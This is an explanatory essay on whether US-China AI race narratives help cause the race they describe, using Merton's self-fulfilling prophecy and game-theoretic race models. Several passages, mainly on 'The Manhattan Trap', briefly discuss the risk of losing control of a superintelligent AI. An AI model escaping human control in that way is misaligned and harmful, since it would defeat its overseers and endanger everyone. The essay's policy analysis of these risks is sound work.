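# AI race narratives and whether they sustain the race they describe

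## What a race narrative claims, and how it could make itself true

A race narrative is the claim that named rivals are competing to reach an AI goal first and that coming second would be very damaging. The most familiar version sets the United States against China. In July 2025 the White House began its AI Action Plan by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a 2024 recommendation to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI.

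Race dynamics, as distinct from talk of a race, occur when rivals speed up or cut precautions because of what they expect each other to do. Either can occur without the other. Much of the argument over the AI race is about how the talk and the behaviour are connected, and it uses a few technical terms.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), American firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the best models at the start of 2026. The Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were catching up, although Chinese companies controlled only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 70 percent for American companies.

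Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Experts disagree widely about when it will arrive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have since become much earlier, and a few researchers think AGI is already here.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could follow soon after AGI if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, since each generation would help build a better one. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. It is disputed whether one would happen, but the possibility gives the race narrative much of its urgency, because a lead of a few months might then widen very fast.

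A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in 2014 for advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder might, for example, disable an enemy's command systems or build up a scientific lead that nobody could close. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that AI offers such an advantage, because Chinese laboratories follow the American ones closely and even the United States' monopoly on the atomic bomb did not last. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks the history of the bomb supports both views, since building it first mattered enormously in the Second World War but coming second or third seems to have mattered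 much less in the Cold War.

### Four contests with one name

Journalists and officials have long used the language of racing loosely. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. Writers described the competition variously as an arms race, a "Sputnik moment", or a battle for talent or for supremacy in Europe. Most used the frame to explain the state of the world, though a growing share used it to argue for a change of policy or criticised it. When people speak of an AI race now, they mostly mean one or more of four contests.

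One race is for economic and technological leadership: market share, technical standards, and the gains from putting AI to work. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) compares this to racing to secure oil, where the leader wants to sell as widely as it can. This race has no finish line and may have no single winner. *The Myth of the AI Race* divides the competition into models, computing infrastructure, standards, and AI built into robots, factories and weapons, and forecasts that each country could lead in some of these. Arbel and Tokson add that AI products show few of the network effects that let a first mover hold a market, since many users can switch models when another is cheaper or more convenient.

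Military AI is an arms race in the ordinary sense, a contest over weapons, intelligence and speed of decision. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has declared that in military AI "speed wins". Being behind could get people killed in a war. But armies build up these capabilities year after year, and Arbel and Tokson point out that a lead lasts only until the other side copies it, unless the leader uses it to permanently cripple its rival.

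Another race is to be first to superintelligence. The race metaphor fits this case best, because a decisive strategic advantage would create a finish line and make second place ruinous. In slides for a talk titled *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) distinguished this race from the "many different competitions" of the time, which had different and changing leaders. He suggested that a race to AGI might not have room for several winners. He also wrote that "Beliefs matter", a point that is important for what follows.

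The commercial contest between laboratories is the easiest to document. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The companies compete for customers and researchers, and most of the leading ones are in the same country, so this contest would continue even if China had no AI industry. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the corporate and military races separately and traces both to competitive pressure on firms and states that feel they must build quickly to survive.

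Arguments about an AI race can easily slide from one contest to another. Senator Ted Cruz argued in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". The strength of that argument depends on which race he meant. If a rule delayed a new chatbot by a month, an American firm might lose some customers. The country would lose its independence only if the contest were for superintelligence and that month turned out to be decisive. Evidence about one contest can also be mistaken for evidence about another. Enormous spending by American laboratories proves that they are competing, but it is very weak evidence about Beijing.

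### Merton's bank

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard name, "self-fulfilling prophecy", to a belief that produces its own evidence. The standard example is also his. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank in 1932, the Last National, which is flourishing and has plenty of cash when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. No bank can repay everyone at once, so the rumour became true once enough people believed it.

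Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". The belief has to be false at first. If the Last National had already been insolvent before the run, its depositors would have been right, but Merton insisted that the bank was sound and would have lasted for years. Afterwards nobody can see this, because whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed doors as proof of having been right all along. Merton called the result a "reign of error". Another of his examples was a pair of nations convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it on.

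Many false beliefs have real consequences without being self-fulfilling. If Washington overestimated China's AI programme and merely wasted money, the belief would not have made itself true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions. The belief must lead to conduct that makes it true, and at least some of those involved must misread the sequence, thinking that their belief only reflected the facts. Biggs also loosens Merton's condition that the belief be false at the outset, because sometimes nobody can say what the true state was before the parties began to interact, as when police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back. He therefore includes beliefs that are "false or arbitrary" and asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. This test suits the AI race, since there may never have been a time when one could have checked whether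 China was racing.

Biggs also gives a warning about Merton's own example, the bank run. Economic historians who re-examined the American bank failures of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed were already weaker than those that survived. Runs could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed one, because large depositors knew its finances better and did not panic. A plausible story of a self-fulfilling prophecy can therefore be wrong about most of the cases it seems to fit. In the AI case, the closest equivalent to the large depositor is probably an intelligence service that knows what the rival is really building.

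### The loop

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this kind of worry about AI early on, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the dangers of race rhetoric alone, of an actual race, and of somebody winning it. Rhetoric can do harm even when no rival is racing, since a legislator who believes in the race may needlessly vote down a safety rule. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict. If someone wins, the danger depends on what the winner does with the power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw real changes of strategy behind the rhetoric, including competition for a small pool of researchers and China's ambition, announced in its 2017 plan, to lead the world in AI. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, made the related charge that the arms-race narrative rests on a mistaken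 view of AI's risks and "introduces significant new risks as a result".

What joins the danger of rhetoric to the danger of a race is a loop with five steps.

1. Officials or executives spread the belief that a rival is racing and that second place would be ruinous.
2. Those who accept it spend more, and drop precautions that they would otherwise have kept.
3. The rival sees the change.
4. The rival responds with spending or haste of its own.
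5. The believers take the response as proof that they were right, and the belief spreads further.

Arbel and Tokson describe almost exactly this loop. In their account, accelerated investment signals aggressive intent, the other side responds, and "each round of investment provides fresh evidence that the competition is real and urgent". They link this to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. They argue that the loop would work this way, but they do not measure whether it does.

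The fourth step can happen even if the rival doesn't share the belief. In Biggs's example, the crowd fights back without ever accepting that it was a violent mob, because the charge has changed its incentives. Likewise, Chinese leaders could think superintelligence is a fantasy and still respond to an American build-up that looks threatening for other reasons.

Any of the steps can fail. Spending might have risen anyway, for profit. The rival may miss the change or dismiss it as bluster. The rival may even do the opposite of what the believers expect. Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that changes behaviour so that it does not come true. For example, a sufficiently frightening account of an AI race might push both governments into an agreement.

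A harder problem is that something resembling the fourth step can happen without fear. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson use the episode to show that a leader's acceleration pulls others along. It also shows that a quick response is weak evidence of motive, since a firm copying a good product and a state answering a threat may produce the same model equally quickly.

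### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The narrative may only describe a race that has other causes, such as profit and military usefulness. Many serious people take this view. *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian policy analysis from oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats competition for AGI as a given to be managed, and its contributors debate whether the greatest risks lie in the race itself or in the uncertain period before AGI arrives.

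On a second view, the narrative helps cause the race through the loop. On a third, it is a cover for other interests. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the label of a US-China arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them government patronage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the narrative through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Arbel and Tokson, who mostly argue for the second view, also call the race a "convenient alibi" for laboratories that neglect safety.

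| Evidence | If the narrative reports a race | If it helps to cause one | If it is a cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's conduct before the story spread | Already hurrying | Slower, or aimed at something else | Could be either |
| News that the rival is not racing | The story weakens | The story persists, and a later response revives it | Speakers keep their demands and change the reason |
| Leaders stop believing the story | Haste continues | Haste declines | Haste continues under another justification |

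The last row, Biggs's counterfactual, separates the causal view from the other two. He applies it to Merton's account of racial discrimination, in which white Americans denied black children a decent education because they thought them less intelligent. Biggs suspects that the belief was largely a rationalisation of hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little. The middle row separates an honest report from a cover by whether the story follows the rival's conduct or the speaker's interests. A speaker who benefits from the story can still be right, as an arms manufacturer can be about an enemy.

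Nobody can experimentally remove the belief from a government. Merton used historical evidence instead of an experiment. White trade unionists kept black workers out on the ground that they were strikebreakers, but strikebreaking by black workers virtually disappeared in the industries whose unions let them in. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to compare what a rival was doing before the other side moved with what it did afterwards.

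In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say they would expect a real race to involve heavy government investment in cutting-edge systems, little movement of talent between leading laboratories and countries, and few frontier models with openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can run once they are published). In 2025 they found the reverse on all three counts and concluded that no race to AGI was under way. Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, still judged in October 2026 that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

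If they are right, the American belief in that contest was false at the start, so Merton's condition holds for it. This does not follow for the other contests. Open weights are particularly weak evidence, because giving models away is also a way to take market share from American firms, which is how AI Frontiers interprets Chinese policy. Open weights can therefore count against a race to superintelligence and in favour of an economic one.

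The three explanations are also compatible. Military competition could have its own causes while the belief in a sprint to superintelligence is partly self-fulfilling, and lobbyists could be using both. Biggs allows for deliberate deception inside a self-fulfilling prophecy. A politician who provokes another state for gain, for example, still needs the public to mistake the resulting hostility for unprovoked aggression. A narrative can also serve as a cover when the people promoting it believe it. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* distinguishes companies and investors who profit from geopolitical threat from laboratory heads such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose early writings show a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all. Biggs's example of homeopaths suggests how the two groups might be related. The homeopaths who believe most fervently in their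 remedies get the best results from patients, so they prosper and the doubters drop out, without anyone deceiving anyone. Investors and ministries may similarly favor the AI executives with the strongest convictions.

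## How a belief about a rival changes the best choice

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to develop AI cautiously or to race, and neither can see the other's decision in time to change its own. The numbers for how much each government values each outcome are invented, and they are the same for both.

A government's payoff is 4 if it and its rival are both cautious, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it is cautious while its rival races. Racing alone is worth a little less than joint caution because the government has hurried a dangerous technology and might lose control of it. If q is the government's estimate of the probability that its rival is racing, caution is worth 4(1 − q) + 0q = 4 − 4q on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q. Caution is therefore the better choice only if q is below one third.

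Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, and either can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag after his partner has left gets nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can do better by changing only his own choice. Which one comes about depends on what each hunter expects the other to do.

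Suppose an intelligence briefing raises q from 20% to 60%. The value of caution falls from 3.2 to 1.6 and the value of racing from 2.8 to 2.4, so the government races, although the technology hasn't changed and the briefing may be wrong. If the rival notices, it has to raise its own estimate of the chance that the government will race, and it may start racing too. A false briefing could then come true because the government acted on it, just as a false rumor of insolvency ruins a sound bank in Merton's example.

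### Changing one number at a time

Now suppose the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the government is confident of controlling what it builds and expects to dominate its rival. Racing is then worth 5 − 3q, which is more than 4 − 4q whatever q is, so the briefing has no effect on the decision. Both governments race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects questioned separately, each of whom does better by betraying the other whatever the other does.

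If two racing governments would probably lose control of their AI, the payoff when both race might fall from 2 to −1. If racing against a cautious rival is still worth 5, the expected value of racing is then 5 − 6q, which is better than caution only when q is below one half. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Here the briefing makes the government hold back, because racing was worth 3.8 and caution 3.2 when q was 20%, but racing is worth 1.4 and caution 1.6 when q is 60%.

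| Payoff to one government | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| It is cautious, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Racing is the better choice when q is | above 1/3 | anything | below 1/2 |

The same news about a rival can therefore start a race, stop one or change nothing. Chicken offers little comfort, though, because each government wants the other to back down and so has a reason to announce that it will race regardless. If both commit before hearing the other's announcement, they both race, which is the worst outcome for each.

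### "They are racing" and "the winner takes all"

The race narrative combines a claim about q, "they are racing," with a claim about the payoffs, "the winner takes all." The second claim makes racing alone look better and coming second look worse.

Believing that a rival is racing can be enough to make a government race in the stag hunt, but it doesn't change the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does. A politician who thinks AI is a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs no evidence about China to favor racing, and would have no reason to slow down if China were proved not to be racing. This complicates one test for telling whether someone is honestly reporting a race or using it as cover for other interests. Someone unmoved by good news about the rival may have a hidden motive, but may also just believe the prize makes racing the better choice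 either way.

"The winner takes all" appeals to both ambition and fear. Ambition turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by raising the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5. Fear leaves the game a stag hunt but makes caution harder to sustain. If second place is worth −4 instead of 0, caution is worth 4 − 8q and is the better choice only while q is below one seventh. A government that dreads coming second will therefore race on weak evidence that its rival will race, even if it has no wish to win. In chicken, fear can remove the last reason for restraint. If second place is worth −2, defeat is worse than the crash, and racing is the better choice at every q.

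Only the claim that the rival is racing can make itself true in Merton's sense, and it does so in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma the rival would have raced anyway, and in chicken the claim tends to defeat itself, like Merton's suicidal prophecies. Racing doesn't make the prize any bigger, so a false belief that the winner takes all stays false. But if both governments hold it, both will race, and each will then be right that the other is racing. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the pro-racing view overestimates the racer's own gains, and this argument therefore matters even to people who are sure they know what Beijing is doing.

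### How close the rival is

Real governments and companies choose how cautious to be, not just whether to be cautious, and they care how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from.

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins,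 and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which is the worst version of the fear described above.

They solve the model for three states of information.

In one scenario, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n for n equal teams. These effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams take no risk. Otherwise, they take more risk as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

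In another case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then take precautions, while weak teams take risks. A team that takes risks wins only if every other team is even weaker, so disasters happen in races where all the teams are weak.

In the last case, everyone knows everyone's capability, so only the gap, Δ, between the leader and the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader lowers its safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up, which happens at s = Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1), the leader's AI is 80% safe if its lead is 0.8, but only 20% safe if its lead is 0.2, which makes a disaster likely.

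The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As one would expect, less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and so does a technology in which skill counts for more than risk-taking (a higher μ). More teams usually make it more dangerous. An exception is when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because many teams are unlikely to all be weak.

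Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The danger is never greater when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead can't tell whether a gamble would help. With full enmity, knowing everyone's capability is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own. With less enmity, knowing only one's own can be more dangerous, as in the third row of the table.

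On this model, two claims people make about AI rivals would be especially harmful. One is that the rival is right behind, which makes the gap seem smaller, so the leader takes fewer precautions. The other is that the rival's success would be a catastrophe, which raises e. A leader who believed that the gap was wide and that the rival's success would be tolerable could take more precautions.

A government that wrongly thinks it is behind would be safer if it learned the truth. The model doesn't justify keeping governments uninformed, because the information in it is always accurate, whereas the worry about race narratives is mostly that they are false. The model's case of total ignorance also fits companies much less well now that they publish test results for every new AI system. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this case was close to real life, because people knew what resources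 they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

### When a small lead is not decisive

A further assumption does a lot of the work in that model. The team with the highest score always wins, so when two teams are level the slightest cut in safety is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop this assumption. They keep the trade-off between safety and speed, with two states as players, but let luck affect the result. Writing k₁ and k₂ for the two scores, the first state wins with probability

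e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and m is what they call decisiveness. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning. A side with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of the time at m = 1 and about 95% of the time at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the side with the higher score always wins, and the result is the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

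More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves the odds of winning by more. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. But the result that matters for policy changes, because making everyone's capability public is now worse than keeping it private only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the plotted case. Disclosure can reveal that the rivals are level, which is dangerous, or that they are far apart, which lets both relax. When luck matters enough, even rivals who know they are level won't take large risks for a small improvement in their odds.

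Emery-Xu and colleagues support this with historical examples. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much another year's work would achieve, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing key results. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the Americans spent heavily and became more willing to take risks. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the US government that it had underestimated the Soviet Union, which was just ahead, and the government sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no such response.

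These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues have no direct measure of decisiveness, so they infer it from how certain people sounded. Also, the United States was at war by 1942. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that leading AI laboratories publish their results and still invest in safety, which the older model would not predict. They also warn readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own.

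Nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to settle the race believes, in effect, that m is very high. People who believe the most dramatic version of the race narrative therefore think they are in the conditions where news of a close rival does the most harm. Someone who expects steady progress and quick imitation should be much less worried by the same news, and should generally welcome openness.

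Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a losing state's tests are dangerous too, each state gains less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. A weak state becomes more careful because its choices now affect the risk of disaster even if it loses, but overall risk still rises. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models states racing with a risky technology, reaches a slightly more hopeful conclusion about the state that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

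### Which game the superpowers are playing

None of these models starts from the question of why anyone would enter the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) criticise Armstrong and colleagues for this and address the question in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

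If both countries keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of A or B. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c, the danger. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so a danger of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a danger of 3 gives a stag hunt. With a danger of 3, caution is better only while the chance that the rival accelerates is below one third.

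The report's title is therefore stronger than its result, which is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries think the prize outweighs the danger. That makes "the winner takes all" the crucial claim, because it is about the size of A − B.

Abraham and colleagues then let the game run for many rounds, with a probability p in each round that AGI does not arrive. Countries can now punish each other for accelerating. Joint caution can last if p is high and countries gain more from ordinary progress at the baseline than when both accelerate. Caution is harder to sustain when AGI seems close, because little time is left to punish anyone. Talk of imminent AGI can therefore encourage racing even if nobody's opinion of the rival or the prize has changed.

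The main weakness of the model is that it sets the danger at c whether one country accelerates or both do. Once the rival has accelerated, joining in adds no danger, which is why chicken never appears except under conditions that Abraham and colleagues reject as unrealistic. They acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which is plausible because each would be cutting precautions to keep up with the other. In the example with a danger of 1, suppose that a second racer adds 3 more. Racing against a racer then yields 2 and holding back yields 3, so the game becomes chicken. The model also assumes that both countries see the same prize and the same danger, which leaves out most of what a race narrative might distort. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, builds a series of such games and finds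 that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes that label. It sets the value of a joint pause at zero. Building alone then brings the benefit of winning if the AI stays under control and the harm of doom if it doesn't. If doom is as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than a joint pause once the chance of doom passes 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, and a mutual pause is stable because neither side gains by building alone. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China should be possible in principle.

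This is a good argument against anyone who thinks the danger is large and racing is unavoidable, but a weaker one against people who think the danger is small. If the chance of doom is low enough, both sides might even prefer a race to a joint pause, and there would be no dilemma to escape. Many people presumably see ordinary commercial competition in AI this way. A reader's comment under the essay adds that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from ageing and death could value winning very highly. The essay is also right that fear of coming second can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but as the worked example showed, such fear can lower the threshold so far that a stag hunt becomes almost as hard to keep peaceful.

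### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also think the superpowers face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept two assumptions made by advocates of a race to superintelligence, and argue that these count against racing. The first is that superintelligence gives whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

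If the advantage is decisive, a rival that sees it coming has a strong reason to stop it, by sabotage or a limited attack on data centres and chip factories. Racing safely would require the rival to be unaware of the stakes, deceived about American progress, or confident enough of winning to wait. If the rival is unaware, there is nobody to race against. Deception is unlikely to work for a project of that size, and if the rival is confident, the race is too close for the United States to slow down for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because China can keep pace if it can steal the work and has more reason to attack if it can't.

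The same assumption makes loss of control more likely and more serious. An AI that could defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. It would probably have to improve very suddenly, because slow progress would give rivals time to copy it or intervene. Sudden progress also makes methods of control hardest to develop. Even a perfectly obedient system would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy, which winning was meant to protect.

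Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer joint restraint to racing, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for a race, and 2 and 0 when one side races alone. The paper's table gives the 2 to the cautious side, which contradicts the text and looks like a slip. If the 2 goes to the racer instead, caution is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races is below eight ninths. When joint restraint is so much better than the alternatives, a government can tolerate a lot of doubt about its rival, so inspections needn't be perfect.

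They expect inspections to be feasible for superintelligence, though not for AI in general. Arms control often fails because an inspection good enough to prove compliance also exposes military secrets. A superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI because of its enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or use far less computing power.

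Their own example shows how much the choice still depends on the estimate of what the rival will do. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If subjugation is as bad as extinction, as a state concerned only with its survival might judge, the United States should build. If it could reduce the chance of China building to 5%, it should refrain. Someone who convinces the United States that China is racing can therefore lead it to take a risk it would otherwise refuse.

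Advocates of racing can reply to Katzke and Futerman by giving up the first assumption. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and others think that spying would soon erase any lead. But without a decisive advantage to win, countries have much less reason to rush. Advocates would still have the case for a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman describe as the dominant view in American politics and do not try to refute.

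The second assumption is the more vulnerable one. A state that cares only about survival has little to gain from dominating others, so it starts with little temptation to race alone. A more ambitious state might value victory above joint restraint, and a confident one might put the risk of losing control at 1% and accept it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but say that a "non-negligible" chance of it, or of war or domestic upheaval, would make both sides prefer restraint. That doesn't follow, because the chance has to be large enough to outweigh the prize, as the LessWrong essay's thresholds show.

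A race also doesn't require both states to be ambitious or overconfident. If one government in the worked example has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and the other has those of the stag hunt, the first will race whatever it expects the other to do. The second would have preferred restraint, but once it understands the first government's payoffs, it has to race too.

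## Who spreads the race narrative, and why

Many of the people in Washington who make claims about how close China is, and how much the winner of an AI race would gain, also build or sell AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further, saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". "When the chips are down", his April 2026 paper with Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the story's history. Liu drew on the same research for a May 2026 article in Transformer, which covers AI policy.

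Liu's article relies mostly on what companies and officials put on the record, such as testimony, advertisements, essays and policy submissions. It also uses government contracts, political donations, the careers of people who moved between companies, think tanks and the White House, and comments from specialists on China. This evidence can show who told the story, to whom, and what they wanted at the time, but not whether they believed it. It is also weak evidence that the story changed policy, because in every example somebody invoked China, and nobody knows how the same requests would have fared otherwise.

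Liu also discloses some interests. Transformer's primary funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, which hired the foundation's former chief executive in 2025. It also funded two of the research organisations that Liu names as promoters of the race narrative. Hashim edits Transformer, so the article and the paper are not independent of each other.

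### From a Chinese plan to American budgets

Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030, a goal that CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* calls "aspirational". The race narrative therefore began with a real document, and Americans mostly added the claim that coming second would be a historic defeat. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

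Technology companies soon began using the race narrative to argue against restrictions on their work. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government.

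Eric Schmidt changed his position in a similar way. As chief executive of Google, he argued that American internet companies should operate in China, and he wanted Google to stay even after a major cyberattack in 2009, according to *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022). In 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which told the government that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". In November 2024 he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind, which The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported as a shift from his earlier view.

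Both men spoke well of China when they wanted its market and warned about it when they wanted something from Washington. Their records are consistent with self-interest, but also with a sincere change of mind, because China's technology companies became much stronger in those years.

The commission, which Liu describes as "stacked with industry insiders", recommended more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. So people from the industry were advising the government to buy more from it. Their advice may still be right, since the people who understand a technology often work for the companies that sell it.

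Defence firms made the same case. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, which also pressed for a larger AI budget, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The warnings may have contributed to this spending, but the armed forces have their own reasons to want better software. In 2019, before most of this money arrived, the AI Now Institute had already identified the technology industry and the defence establishment as the loudest proponents of an AI arms race.

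### How AGI became the finish line

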